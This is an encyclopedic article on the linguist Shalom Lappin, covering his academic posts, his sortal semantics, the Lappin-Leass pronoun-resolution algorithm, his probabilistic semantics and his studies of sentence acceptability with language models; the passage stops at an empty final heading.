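# Shalom Lappin: career, research on language and writing on AI risk

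## Education and posts, from philosophy at Brandeis to Queen Mary

Shalom Lappin is a computational linguist who trained as a philosopher. He is Professor of Natural Language Processing at Queen Mary University of London, Emeritus Professor of Computational Linguistics at King's College London, and Chief Scientist of a research centre at the University of Gothenburg. He has published on logic, grammar, sentence meaning and how people learn language since the 1970s, and on the dangers of artificial intelligence since 2017.

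Computational linguistics studies human language using algorithms and computer models. Natural language processing is its engineering side, which builds programs that translate, summarise or answer questions. Much of Lappin's earlier work belongs to formal semantics, which describes the meaning of sentences in the language of logic. For example, "every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or other, or that there is one particular book they all read. In logic these meanings have different formulas, with "every" before "some" in the first and after it in the second.

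His later work relies on language models, which assign probabilities to sequences of words. For example, a language model gives "the dog chased the cat" a higher probability than "the dog cat the chased". The large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots are very large neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting numerical weights.

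### The thesis on sorts

Lappin took a BA in philosophy at York University in Toronto in 1970 and spent the following year studying philosophy and linguistics at Tel Aviv University. He then went to Brandeis University in Massachusetts for an MA (1973) and a doctorate in philosophy. The curriculum vitae in Academia Europaea's *Shalom Lappin* dates the doctorate to 1975 and King's College London's *Shalom Lappin* dates it to 1976, perhaps because universities often confer a degree some months after accepting the thesis. His supervisor was Fred Sommers, a philosopher who had worked on which predicates can sensibly apply to which things. The committee included the logician Jan van Heijenoort and the linguist Ray Jackendoff.

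The thesis, *The Semantics of Sortal Structure*, concerns sentences such as "the number seven is green". The sentence is grammatical, but numbers are not the sort of thing that has a colour. Philosophers call such sentences sortally incorrect. A predicate's sort is the class of things of which it can be true or false, so the sort for "green" includes snow, even though snow is white, but not the number seven.

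In *Sorts, ontology, and metaphor* (1981), a book whose subtitle repeats the title of the thesis, Lappin held that sortally incorrect sentences such as "seven is green" are neither true nor false. Calling them false would preserve the logic in which every statement is either true or false. But if "seven is green" is false, "seven is not green" ought to be true, and that sounds hardly better, because it seems to suggest that seven could have been another colour.

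That position raises a problem for classical logic, which counts "seven is green or seven is not green" as true whatever the facts. If "seven is green" has no truth value, that rule is in doubt. Lappin therefore required any adequate theory to keep the parts of classical logic that have nothing to do with sorts, and to capture the inferences that do depend on them, such as the one from "it is green" to "it is not a number". The theory also had to separate sortal incorrectness from other reasons why a sentence might lack a truth value. Many philosophers hold that "the present king of France is bald" is neither true nor false because France has no king, even though kings can be bald. Finally, the theory had to cover adverbs, as in "the stone fell reluctantly", where the verb suits stones but the adverb does not.

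Lappin judged that none of the existing theories fully met these requirements. *Sorts, ontology, and metaphor* covers the logical theory of types, several schools of linguistic semantics and the philosophical view that sortally incorrect sentences are simply false.

The book's other main claim is that a sentence need not break a sortal rule for a listener to take it as a metaphor. Lappin agreed that a sentence that does break one, such as "silence is golden", can only make sense as a metaphor. But someone who remarks that a minister is skating on thin ice usually means it as a metaphor too, even though ministers can skate. He concluded that the interpretation of metaphors belongs to pragmatics, the study of how speakers use sentences in context, and not to semantics. Decades later, his research on acceptability returned to the question of why a grammatical sentence can still sound wrong,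 using probabilities instead of logic.

### From philosophy to linguistics to computing

Academia Europaea and King's College London agree on most of the posts that followed.

| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–80 | Ben Gurion University of the Negev | Taught philosophy |
| 1980–84 | University of Ottawa | Visiting professor of linguistics; associate professor and chair of the department from 1981 |
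| 1984–88 | University of Haifa | Associate professor |
| 1988–89 or 1988–90 | Tel Aviv University | Associate professor of linguistics |
| 1989–93 | IBM T.J. Watson Research Center, New York State | Visiting scientist, then research staff member |
| 1990–93 | City University of New York, Graduate Center | Adjunct professor of linguistics |
| 1993–99 | SOAS, University of London | Linguistics department; professor from 1995 |
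| 1999–2000 | King's College London | Professor, philosophy |
| 2000–05 | King's College London | Professor, computer science; head of the Natural Language Processing Group |
| From 2005 | King's College London | Professor of computational linguistics, philosophy; now emeritus, informatics |
| From 2015 | University of Gothenburg | Professor; director of CLASP until January 2023, Chief Scientist since |
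| By about 2023 | Queen Mary University of London | Professor of natural language processing (part-time) |

The academy's biography says Lappin was a visiting scientist at IBM in 1989–90 and joined its staff only in 1990, so he probably kept his tenured post in Tel Aviv during his first year in New York. The King's biography lists him at IBM for the whole period from 1989, which likely explains the disagreement over Tel Aviv. It also places his Haifa post in linguistics, while the academy's places it in the English department.

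Lappin formally moved from philosophy to linguistics when he went to Ottawa in 1980, after working towards the change for some time. He had published an introduction to philosophical linguistics with the philosopher Asa Kasher in 1977, and from 1979 he wrote with the linguist Nomi Erteschik-Shir about "islands", the parts of a sentence out of which a speaker cannot move a question word. For example, English speakers reject "what did you meet the man who bought?", although its meaning is easy to guess. During the 1980s his articles were mostly about pronouns and quantifiers, words such as "every" and "many".

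His work changed more deeply at IBM, where he joined the Natural Language Group in the research centre's computer science department. There he worked with Michael McCord on Slot Grammar, a framework for analysing sentences automatically, and began developing an algorithm for deciding what a pronoun refers to. He had tried computational work only once before, in a 1988 paper on a bilingual dictionary for machine translation, but at IBM it was his job. A program of this kind has to return some answer for every pronoun in whatever text its user supplies, whereas a theorist can test an account of pronouns on a few dozen well-chosen sentences.

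At SOAS, Lappin was back in a linguistics department, and he challenged the most influential school in the field. In 1997 he and David Johnson published a critique of the Minimalist Program, Noam Chomsky's attempt to reduce grammar to a few very general principles. A book on the same theme followed in 1999. *The Structure of Unscientific Revolutions* (2000), a further article with Johnson and Robert Levine, drew replies, and the three of them responded twice.

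Lappin joined King's as a philosopher in 1999, moved to computer science a year later and returned to philosophy in 2005. During these years machine learning became central to his research. He was particularly interested in how much of a child's knowledge of grammar must be inborn. Chomsky and his followers had long argued that the language children hear is too limited and imperfect for them to learn its grammar from experience alone. Lappin and the computational linguist Alexander Clark examined that argument in *Linguistic Nativism and the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2011), using mathematical results on what a learner can and cannot infer from data.

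This work also brought him public recognition. The British Academy elected him a Fellow in July 2010. It could choose at most 38 scholars based in Britain that year, according to King's College London's *FBA for two King's professors* (2010). The Jewish Chronicle attributed the honour to his research on how children learn languages. He told its reporter that he wanted to show "how much of learning is nurture versus nature", according to Lyons's *Anti Israel boycott professor elected to academy*.

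Academia Europaea, a Europe-wide academy whose members are nominated by their peers and admitted by invitation, elected Lappin in 2014. He chaired its section for linguistics and philology from 2011 to 2014. The academy's membership entry, *Shalom Lappin*, also lists a professorial fellowship from Britain's Economic and Social Research Council for 2012 to 2015. The fellowship funded a project called "The Probabilistic Representation of Linguistic Knowledge", which led to his research on predicting acceptability.

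### CLASP

That project became the basis for the Centre for Linguistic Theory and Studies in Probability (CLASP), in Gothenburg's Department of Philosophy, Linguistics and Theory of Science. Lappin became its first director in September 2015. Chatzikyriakidis and Lappin (2017) wrote in *CLASP Annual Report 2015-16* that the centre's purpose was research and doctoral training in computational linguistics, above all in the use of probabilistic methods to study language. They hoped to learn more about the cognitive foundations of language and to use what they learned to improve language technology.

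The Swedish Research Council paid for the centre with a ten-year grant from a scheme to bring leading researchers to Sweden. According to the council's *Implementation of the grant for international recruitment of leading researchers* (2021), the head of a university applied and named the person the university wanted to hire. The council made 19 grants after calls in 2013 and 2014, totalling SEK 1.94 billion. Each was worth between SEK 36 million and SEK 150 million over seven to ten years. Recruits had to work at least half-time in Sweden, which left room for a second affiliation elsewhere, and Lappin kept his links with London throughout.

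By January 2017 CLASP had four doctoral students and was preparing its first conference, on logic and machine learning. Chatzikyriakidis and Lappin described these as two streams of research that had developed largely separately. Lappin was better placed than most to bring them together because he had spent the first half of his career in logic and much of the second in machine learning. At Gothenburg he also began writing for a wider public, with a 2017 article on real and imagined AI dangers, written with the computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi, and a 2025 book on the AI revolution.

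An international panel reviewed the recruitment scheme halfway through and interviewed Lappin in September 2020. It judged the scheme a success overall but complained that almost none of the universities had made clear how they would support the new research groups after the funding ended. Sharid Loáiciga, CLASP's coordinating director, reported in *CLASP Annual Report 2025* (2026) that nine students had taken doctorates there in ten years and that two more were close to finishing. The department has kept several permanent posts and a separate doctoral programme in computational linguistics. The centre's future as an organisation is less certain. The grant reached its original end in 2025, though the council has let CLASP spend what remains until the end of 2027. Loáiciga was already writing of a project coming to an end and of a concluding volume of papers.

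Lappin gave up the directorship in January 2023. According to Loáiciga in *CLASP Annual Report 2023* (2024), he asked to hand over his administrative duties and stayed on as Chief Scientist. Robin Cooper, an emeritus professor at Gothenburg, became acting head. Lappin has since reduced his involvement further, but he still does research with CLASP's members and advises younger colleagues, as Loáiciga noted in *CLASP Annual Report 2024* (2025). The University of Gothenburg's staff page, *Shalom Lappin*, still lists him as director.

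### Queen Mary

The starting date of the Queen Mary chair is harder to establish. Neither King's nor Queen Mary University of London's *Prof Shalom Lappin* gives one. Chatzikyriakidis and Lappin's *CLASP Annual Report 2020* (2021) lists Queen Mary's language-processing laboratory among the centre's external partners and mentions joint work on acceptability. It mentions no post, though such a report would not necessarily include one. An undated author note, The Portobello Bookshop's *Shalom Lappin*, does give him the title. It also places Jean-Philippe Bernardy, his co-editor on *Algebraic Structures in Natural Language* (2023), at Gothenburg, and Bernardy left CLASP in April 2023. So Lappin probably held the chair by early 2023 and may have held it for some years before that.

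The post is part-time, in the School of Electronic Engineering and Computer Science. One of his doctoral students there works on words with several meanings across languages, and another works on ways to detect claims that fact-checkers have already examined. Lappin also writes on antisemitism, the subject of his book *The New Antisemitism* (2024).

His current research compares language models with human speakers. In May 2026 he gave a talk to a reading group at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, on how each represents language and reasons about the world. In *Comparing LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin argued that LLMs often perform impressively on language tasks but process language differently from people and, for the most part, learn to reason less efficiently.

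## Computing what pronouns refer to and what sentences mean

At IBM, Lappin took up what linguists call "anaphora resolution", the problem of working out what a pronoun refers to. Translation programs have to solve it. English uses "it" for both a printer and a file, but the German pronoun depends on the noun's gender, so a program has to identify which noun "it" stands for before choosing the German pronoun.

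*An Algorithm for Pronominal Anaphora Resolution* (Lappin and Leass, 1994) presented a program that works out what pronouns refer to almost entirely from grammar. Herbert Leass had worked on the program at IBM's scientific centre in Germany. It uses no information about what a noun such as "printer" or "file" means beyond the noun's number and gender.

### How the algorithm works

The program first uses Michael McCord's Slot Grammar to parse the sentence, which means working out which phrase is the subject, which is the object and which phrases sit inside others. The program then sets aside any "it" that refers to nothing, as in "it is important to save the file".

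Next, the program rules out candidates that do not agree with the pronoun, so "she" cannot refer to "the printers". It also rules out candidates on syntactic grounds. In "she likes her", the two pronouns must refer to different people, and in "he believes that the man is amusing", "he" cannot refer to the man. Reflexives such as "himself" have separate rules because they usually refer to something nearby in the same clause. In the texts Lappin and Leass used for tuning, these early steps alone settled about a third of the cases that the program got right.

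The remaining candidates are ranked by salience, which is how prominent a noun phrase is at that point in the text. A noun phrase scores 100 for appearing in the current sentence. Its grammatical role adds 80 if it is the subject, 70 if it follows "there is" or "there are", 50 if it is the direct object, and 40 if it is an indirect object or follows a preposition that goes with the verb. It gets another 80 if it is not part of a larger noun phrase, and 50 if it is not inside an adverbial phrase at the start of a sentence, such as "in the next panel". Lappin and Leass chose the values by trial and error and called the exact numbers arbitrary, since only how they compare matters.

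Each time the program reaches a new sentence, it halves all the old scores. If an earlier pronoun refers to a noun phrase, the program combines their points, so things the text keeps mentioning stay prominent. For each pronoun it interprets, the program also adds 35 points to any candidate with the same grammatical role and subtracts 175 from any candidate that comes after the pronoun. It then chooses the candidate with the highest score, or the nearest one if there is a tie.

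In one of the paper's examples, taken from a computer manual, the first sentence is "You have not waited for the file to close." The second begins "You may have asked to print on the virtual printer, but it cannot print" and later mentions an output file. The syntactic rules exclude the output file as the referent of "it", and "it" cannot refer to "you". The remaining candidates are the printer and the file from the first sentence.

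| Reason for points | Printer | File (old scores halved) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence it appears in | 100 | 50 |
| Grammatical role | 40 (follows a preposition) | 40 (subject) |
| Not part of a larger noun phrase | 80 | 40 |
| Not inside an adverbial phrase | 50 | 25 |
| Same role as "it" | 0 | 35 |
| Total | 270 | 190 |

The program correctly chooses the printer. Without the halving, the file would have had 345 points and won.

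### The blind test

Lappin and Leass tuned the program on five computer manuals, then tested it without further changes on sentences from a collection of 48 manuals. It found the right noun phrase for 310 of 360 pronouns, or 86%. For comparison, they ran a version of an algorithm that Jerry Hobbs had published in 1978, which searches the structure of the sentence in a fixed order and takes the first noun phrase that fits. That version got 295 right, or 82%. Both programs used the same rules for excluding candidates, so the difference came from how they chose among the rest.

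That lead depends on the type of text. In the 290 cases where the pronoun referred to something in its own sentence, the new program was right 89% of the time and Hobbs's algorithm 81%. In the other 70 cases, where the pronoun referred to something in the sentence before, Hobbs's algorithm was right 87% of the time and the new program 74%. At those rates, Hobbs's algorithm would be more accurate overall in any text where more than about two in five pronouns referred back to an earlier sentence. Manuals have few such pronouns, but other kinds of writing may have many more.

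The test was also somewhat artificial. Lappin and Leass lightly edited sentences that the parser would have got wrong, so the program would probably have done worse on unedited text. They included only pronouns whose correct referent was among the program's candidates, though earlier tests suggested that this was the case about 98% of the time. But they also left out pronouns with only one candidate, which made the test harder.

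Some errors show what a purely grammatical method lacks. One manual has a sentence about a green indicator that is lit when the controller is on, followed by "It shows that the DC power supply voltages are at the correct levels." A reader knows that "it" means the indicator, because indicators show things. The program gave the indicator and the controller equal scores, because both are subjects, and chose the controller because it was nearer.

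Lappin and Leass also switched off parts of the scoring to see what each contributed. Accuracy fell to 64% without the preference for recent sentences, but only to 83% without the points for grammatical role. With no scoring at all, the algorithm always chose the nearest remaining candidate, and accuracy was 51%.

Adding information about which words go together helped surprisingly little. Ido Dagan had developed a method that counts how often, for example, "message" is the object of "send". In the manuals, it was the object of "send" 289 times and of "display" once. Combining such counts with the salience scores raised accuracy from 86% to 89%. The counts alone were much less accurate than the salience scores. Lappin and Leass concluded that structure and recency could be mostly sufficient for resolving pronouns, at least in texts of this kind.

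Lappin returned to the study of reference three decades later. *Coreference as an Indicator of Context Scope in Multimodal Narrative* (Ilinykh, Lappin and colleagues, 2025) compared stories that people and AI models wrote about sequences of pictures. People switched between characters and objects in varied ways while keeping the references consistent. The models were worse at keeping track of such mixed references, even though their stories seemed to be getting better.

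In the 2000s he also worked with Jonathan Ginzburg and Raquel Fernández on fragments in dialogue, such as "Paris" in answer to "where did you go?", which a listener has to complete from what came before. In *Classifying Non-Sentential Utterances in Dialogue* (2007), they used machine learning to sort such fragments into types.

### Equivalent sentences with different meanings

Lappin and Chris Fox of the University of Essex took up an older problem in formal semantics concerning intensions. The intension of an expression is its meaning, as distinct from the things it applies to. Richard Montague, the logician whose work from around 1970 shaped the field, defined intensions using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. On this view, the meaning of "interest rates rose" is in effect the set of all possible worlds in which interest rates rose.

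Defining a sentence's meaning by the possible worlds in which it is true works badly for belief. Logically equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds, so they would have the same meaning, and anyone who believed one would have to believe the other. Lappin (2014), in *Intensions as Computable Functions*, gives the example of two mathematical truths: every prime number is divisible only by itself and 1, and two sets are identical if each contains the other. Both are true in every possible world, but John may believe the first and have no opinion about the second, perhaps because he has never heard of set theory.

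In *Foundations of Intensional Semantics* (2005), Fox and Lappin proposed a logic that distinguishes such sentences. It represents meanings with expressions from the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that can express any computer program. Each expression has a type, which shows what kind of thing it stands for, such as an individual, a property or a proposition. Separate rules determine when a proposition is true.

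The logic has two relations where Montague's has one. If *s* and *t* are propositions, *s* ≅ *t* means that they are equivalent (each is true if the other is), and *s* = *t* means that they are the same proposition. Identity implies equivalence, but not the reverse. Belief relates a person to a proposition, so if John believes *s* and *s* = *t*, then he believes *t*. If *s* and *t* are only equivalent, he may not believe *t*. The two mathematical truths are equivalent but not identical, which is the result Fox and Lappin wanted.

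Fox and Lappin also wanted the logic to be practical for computers. Montague's logic allows statements about properties of properties, and no program can list all the theorems of such a logic. They restricted theirs so that a program can. The restrictions also keep out paradoxes, which easily arise when a function can apply to itself. Their types are also more flexible than Montague's. As Lappin (2014) points out in *Curry Typing, Polymorphism, and Fine-Grained Intensionality*, "finished early" can apply to a person or a concert without having a separate type for each.

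### Meanings as procedures

The 2005 logic allowed equivalent sentences to differ in meaning by giving them different expressions, but it did not explain what the difference was. Lappin acknowledged this and looked for an answer in the theory of programming languages, which distinguishes what a program computes (its denotational meaning) from how it computes it (its operational meaning).

Two sorting programs show the difference. One repeatedly moves the smallest remaining number to a new list, so given 3, 1, 2 it takes 1, then 2, then 3. The other swaps neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order, turning 3, 1, 2 into 1, 3, 2 and then into 1, 2, 3. Both programs sort every list correctly, so they have the same denotational meaning, but their operational meanings differ because they take different steps.

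Lappin proposed that the intension of a word or sentence is a procedure of this kind, the one speakers use to work out what the expression applies to or whether it is true. The two mathematical truths about primes and sets then differ in meaning because their proofs take different steps. Fox and Lappin (2013) say in *Type-Theoretic Logic with an Operational Account of Intensionality* that, instead of a proof, the procedure could consist of the observations someone makes before applying a word to an object.

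Reinhard Muskens and Yiannis Moschovakis had already suggested that meanings are algorithms, but both kept possible worlds, so the algorithm gives a result relative to a world. Lappin thought the worlds were unnecessary because the difference between two procedures doesn't depend on them.

One difficulty with his account is that it assumes suitable procedures exist for most ordinary words, which Fox and Lappin describe as an empirical question. It is also unclear how people who use different procedures can share a meaning. In a later example, Lappin compares an electronic tuner with a method that reads musical notes off a graph of sound frequencies. Both identify the same notes, but he treats "A sharp" as having a different intension for each. By that standard, two musicians who recognise the note in different ways would seem to mean different things by its name.

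### The case against possible worlds

Lappin also objects that neither a computer nor a mind could represent possible worlds. In *Towards a Computationally Viable Framework for Semantic Representation* (2018), he starts from the standard idea that a world corresponds to a consistent set of propositions that, for each proposition, contains either it or its negation. Such a set is infinite. A grammar can generate infinitely many sentences from a few rules, but no one has rules that generate all the facts of a world.

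Even a finite description of a world could be hard to check for consistency. Suppose the description is one long formula, made of simple statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". The formula is consistent if some combination of true and false for the simple statements makes the whole formula true. With 100 simple statements there are about 10³⁰ combinations. There are often shortcuts, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

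This part of the argument is weaker than it looks. If the simple statements are independent, one can list each as true or false without contradiction. A search is necessary only if the description includes more complicated statements. Lappin assumes it does because he wants it to include general laws, such as those of physics. His point about the endless facts of a world does not depend on that assumption.

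Lappin considers several replies from defenders of possible worlds. Montague held that semantics is a branch of mathematics, so it does not matter whether anyone could compute its objects. Lappin answers that the theory then no longer explains how people understand language. Others say that the theory describes what speakers know and leaves aside how they process it. Lappin responds that linguists reject some theories of grammar because sentences would take too long to parse under them, and that semantics should meet the same standard.

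A more modest reply is to represent only the manageable part of each world. Lappin objects that part of a world is not a world, and that many different worlds could share the same part. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker treats possibilities as divisions that depend on context. In a conversation about tomorrow's weather, for example, distinguishing rain from no rain might be enough. Lappin complains that Stalnaker gives no procedure for drawing the divisions.

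### Probabilities in place of worlds

In 2012 Lappin and Jan van Eijck proposed that the probability of a sentence is the total probability of the possible worlds in which it is true. In *Probabilistic Type Theory and Natural Language Semantics* (2015), Lappin, Robin Cooper, Simon Dobnik and Staffan Larsson rejected that approach because it requires probabilities for whole worlds. Their theory instead gives probabilities to judgements that a situation is of a certain type, such as the type in which Kim smiles. A situation can be as small as one likes.

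Lappin and his three co-authors had two reasons for using probabilities. Speakers are often unsure whether a word applies, and a theory that allows only true and false cannot represent this uncertainty. The four also doubted that anyone could learn all-or-nothing meanings from the language they hear.

They give "Kim smiles" as an example. Suppose there are three situations in which Kim might be smiling, with independent probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.4. The sentence is true if Kim smiles in at least one. The probability that Kim smiles in none is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.126, so the probability that the sentence is true is 1 − 0.126 = 0.874.

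That number measures uncertainty about whether Kim smiled. Vagueness seems different, since one can know someone's exact height and still hesitate to call them tall. Lappin suggested that vagueness is uncertainty left over from learning a word. In his account, a child estimates how likely competent speakers are to call people of various heights tall. For some heights the evidence never settles whether speakers would use the word, and the remaining uncertainty becomes part of its meaning. He proposed this tentatively and said it was unclear whether probability could account for every kind of vagueness.

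Lappin also had to replace possible worlds in explanations of belief and of words such as "possibly". In his 2018 proposal, "possibly interest rates will rise" is true if a rise has any probability above zero. "Likely" requires a probability above a threshold higher than one half. He represents beliefs as Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show how the probability of one event depends on others. For example, clouds affect the chance of rain and whether the sprinkler is on, and both affect whether the grass is wet. A person's knowledge is the part of their network that matches the real probabilities and causes, provided they have good evidence for it.

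Lappin concedes that exact calculation with large networks can also be intractable, but he argues that approximations often work and that a person can have many small networks instead of one large one. His case against possible worlds therefore rests mainly on the requirement that they be complete. Defenders of worlds who drop that requirement, as Stalnaker does, are closer to Lappin than they first appear. Cooper and colleagues themselves note that probability textbooks call the six results of throwing a die "possible worlds", although each is only a small situation.

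By 2018 Lappin was also critical of the system he had built with Cooper, Dobnik and Larsson. He found it unclear how the system computed the probabilities of sentences, and said that it did not deal explicitly with vagueness or probabilistic reasoning. He had meanwhile begun a different system with Jean-Philippe Bernardy, Rasmus Blanck and Stergios Chatzikyriakidis. *A Compositional Bayesian Semantics for Natural Language* (Bernardy, Blanck and colleagues, 2018) defines the probability of a sentence as the chance that a competent speaker would agree with it, given certain assumptions, so the system does not need an exact height at which people become tall.

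Their program estimates these probabilities by sampling. Suppose the assumptions are that most birds fly and that Tweety is a bird. The program generates many small imaginary situations in which both are true and counts how often Tweety flies. If Tweety flies in 870 of 1,000 situations, the estimate is 0.87.

Aleksandre Maskharashvili joined the group for *Bayesian Inference Semantics* (2019), which added a parser so the system could start from English sentences. The system handles words such as "most" and "often" and still gets most classically valid arguments right. The group wrote its own test arguments to cover chosen patterns of reasoning, so the results do not show that the system can handle ordinary text.

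## Predicting which sentences people find acceptable

While Lappin was bringing probability into semantics, he also used it in the older argument over how much of grammar is inborn. Chomsky and other nativists hold that children, whom adults rarely correct, could not learn to speak without inborn knowledge specific to grammar. Lappin thinks learning methods that also work outside language may be enough.

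### What a learner can infer from examples

Nativists often cite the way English forms questions. "The man is happy" becomes "is the man happy?", so a child might conclude that the first "is" moves to the front. Applied to "the man who is tall is happy", that rule gives "is the man who tall is happy?", but children rarely make such errors. Nativists argue that children hear too few sentences that would correct the rule, so they must be born expecting grammar to depend on structure rather than simply on word order.

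Lappin and the computer scientist Stuart Shieber addressed the dispute in *Machine Learning Theory and Practice as a Source of Insight into Universal Grammar* (2007). They accepted that every learner needs some bias, meaning a tendency to prefer certain hypotheses to others. The two sides disagree about how strong the bias has to be and whether it is specific to language. A learning program can help because researchers can inspect its bias. If a program with a weak, general bias learns some part of grammar, then learning that part does not require a strong inborn bias.

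In their 2011 book on nativism, Lappin and Alexander Clark examined a theorem that some nativists rely on. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that a learner who hears only correct sentences cannot be sure of identifying the right language if the possibilities include every finite language and at least one infinite language. For example, a learner might hear "a very old car", "a very, very old car" and so on. If they guess that "very" can be repeated without limit but there is a limit, no correct sentence will reveal the mistake. If they always guess the lowest limit that fits what they have heard, they will never conclude that there is no limit.

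Clark and Lappin replied that Gold's assumptions are unrealistic. His learner has to succeed even if the sentences arrive in the most misleading order, and it cannot learn from what it does not hear. But a child who never hears a form where they would expect it has some reason to think the form is wrong. Under more realistic assumptions, much richer classes of languages are provably learnable without strong inborn knowledge of grammar.

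Nativists can answer that such a proof shows neither how children actually learn nor that the learnable classes include human languages. Some also argue that if programs need labels for parts of speech or sentence structure, those labels correspond to what is inborn. Lappin and Lau reject that inference in *Gradient Probabilistic Models vs Categorical Grammars* because a program may be able to learn the labels too. Programs can already work out parts of speech from plain text. Clark had also shown how to learn sentence structures from strings of words, though only for some fairly simple artificial languages.

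Chomsky had a separate argument against probability. In 1957 he pointed out that "colourless green ideas sleep furiously" is meaningless but grammatical, while the same words in reverse order are ungrammatical. A program that only counts pairs of words would give both a probability of zero, since neither contains pairs that turn up in ordinary text. But in 2000 Fernando Pereira built a program that also grouped words into classes by how they are distributed in newspapers, and it gave the grammatical version a much higher probability. Chomsky's example therefore shows a weakness in simple word counts rather than in probability generally.

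### Rating damaged sentences

In *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability* (2016), Lau, Clark and Lappin asked whether programs trained only on text could predict how natural a sentence sounds to people. They distinguished this property, acceptability, from grammaticality, which is whether a sentence conforms to the grammar. Researchers can measure acceptability by asking speakers, but they can't observe grammaticality directly because it is a theoretical property. A grammatical sentence may still sound bad because it is hard to follow.

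The three needed sentences ranging from good to bad and did not want to choose the errors themselves, so they took sentences from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts, and used Google Translate to translate them into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese and back into English. In one sentence about hunting, "their firepower was deadly" came back from Spanish as "their firepower was mortal" and from Japanese as "firepower they were fatal". On a scale from 1 to 4, people gave the original sentence an average of 3.69, the Spanish version 3.00 and the Japanese version 1.18. The full set had 2,500 sentences, and the raters were paid workers recruited online.

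Many ratings fell in the middle of the scale. This could have been because people use whatever options a scale offers, so Lau and colleagues asked other raters how even or odd certain numbers were and how fat or thin people in drawings were. Few chose the middle for numbers, but many did for bodies, and the sentence ratings looked like those for bodies. This is good evidence that acceptability comes in degrees. Lau and colleagues acknowledged that grammaticality might still be all-or-nothing, because a strict grammar combined with the effects of memory and attention could also produce intermediate ratings.

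### From probability to acceptability

A sentence's raw probability is a poor guide to how natural it sounds. Long sentences are less probable than short ones, and rare words make any sentence less probable. Lau and colleagues tried several ways to correct for this. The most reliable of those that score the sentence as a whole was SLOR, a formula that Adam Pauls and Dan Klein had devised for another task:

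SLOR = (log P_m(S) − log P_u(S)) / |S|

Here P_m(S) is the probability that the language model gives to sentence S, P_u(S) is the product of the frequencies of its words, and |S| is its length in words. Subtracting the second logarithm removes the effect of rare words, and dividing by |S| removes most of the effect of length.

In an invented example, "I" and "a" each make up one word in 100, "saw" one in 1,000, "cat" one in 10,000 and "yak" one in a million. The word frequencies multiply to 10⁻¹¹ for "I saw a cat" and 10⁻¹³ for "I saw a yak". A model gives the two sentences probabilities of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹. The logarithms below are to base 10.

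| Sentence | log P_m | log P_u | Length | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I saw a cat | −7 | −11 | 4 | 1 |
| I saw a yak | −9 | −13 | 4 | 1 |
| saw I cat a | −12 | −11 | 4 | −0.25 |

The sentence about the cat is 100 times as probable as the one about the yak, but they have the same SLOR. Each is 10,000 times as probable as the product of its words' individual probabilities. The scrambled sentence has the same words as the first but a much lower score, because the model assigns them a low probability in that order.

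Lau and colleagues trained several kinds of model on about 100 million words of ordinary text, without grammatical labels or ratings. A recurrent neural network, which reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of the preceding words, did best on the translated sentences. Its raw log probabilities had a correlation of 0.32 with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. SLOR raised the correlation to 0.53. A more sensible target than 1 is about 0.7, the correlation between a single person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. On sentences from Wikipedia, the network with SLOR reached 0.57 in English and 0.69 in German.

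The results were worse on 133 examples from a syntax textbook by David Adger. The network with SLOR scored only about 0.25, while simple models that use the previous word or two did better, scoring up to about 0.5. Lau and colleagues suggested this was because such examples are short and often go wrong at a single word.

They argued from these results that people's knowledge of grammar could itself be probabilistic. They did not claim to have ruled out a grammar that simply divides sentences into good and bad, but they challenged its defenders to combine it with a precise theory of how people process sentences and then predict the same ratings. They also set aside the question of how children learn language.

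### The exchange with Sprouse

In 2018 the linguist Jon Sprouse and several colleagues objected that these models explain degrees of acceptability at the expense of the basic distinction between acceptable and unacceptable sentences. They tested the network on Adger's examples, on 150 pairs of sentences from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and on all 120 orderings of Chomsky's five words. For the first two sets, they compared it with what they called a binary grammar, the verdicts that linguists had published with the examples. Those verdicts correlated at 0.71 with ordinary speakers' ratings of the journal sentences and at 0.87 with their ratings of Adger's. When the network also had to sort sentences into two classes, its correlations were 0.40 and 0.51.

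Lappin and Lau replied that the binary grammar was a record of human judgements, not a grammar or a model, so the comparison showed only that the network did less well than experts. They argued that treating the verdicts as the output of a grammar in the linguists' heads would assume the point in dispute. If the verdicts are instead treated as an upper limit, the network reached nearly 60% of that limit on both sets. They also noted that Sprouse and his colleagues had trained the network only on the British National Corpus, although training on Wikipedia had generally worked better.

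Lappin and Lau could fairly say that nobody had produced a working grammar with broad coverage to test against the network. But the lack of an alternative doesn't make the network's mistakes less important, so the dispute remains unresolved. The network classified only 76% of the journal sentences correctly, and linguists build theories to explain the kinds of contrasts those sentences show.

Newer models do better on this kind of material. In *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, Liu and Reiter (2026) had LLMs choose the better sentence in each of 150 pairs from the same journal. The models came close to human judgements, but less so when the contrast depended on meaning or harder grammar than when it depended on word forms.

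### Sentences in context

People rarely encounter a sentence on its own, so Lau, Armendariz and colleagues (2020), in *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?*, collected ratings of 250 sentences under three conditions. One group saw each sentence alone, another saw it after the three sentences that preceded it in Wikipedia, and a third saw it after three sentences from an unrelated article.

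Context pushed the ratings towards the middle. Very bad sentences gained 0.45 points on average and very good ones lost 0.08. Because this happened with unrelated text too, Lau and colleagues attributed it mainly to cognitive load, meaning that reading the earlier sentences leaves less attention for the one being rated. Relevant text also raised ratings generally, presumably because it helped people make sense of a garbled sentence. The shift towards the middle remained when Lau later ran an analysis that allowed for the tendency of extreme ratings to be less extreme when measured again.

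The same study tested transformers, the type of neural network behind today's LLMs. The best were BERT and XLNet, which can use the words on both sides of a gap to predict what fills it. Their correlations with human ratings were between 0.70 and 0.74, about the same as the estimate for an individual person. GPT-2, which reads only from left to right, did clearly worse, although it was about the same size as BERT and had trained on three times as much text. This led Lau and colleagues to doubt that reading only from left to right suits the task. Later left-to-right models have done very well, which weakens that argument.

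### Pictures that people ignore

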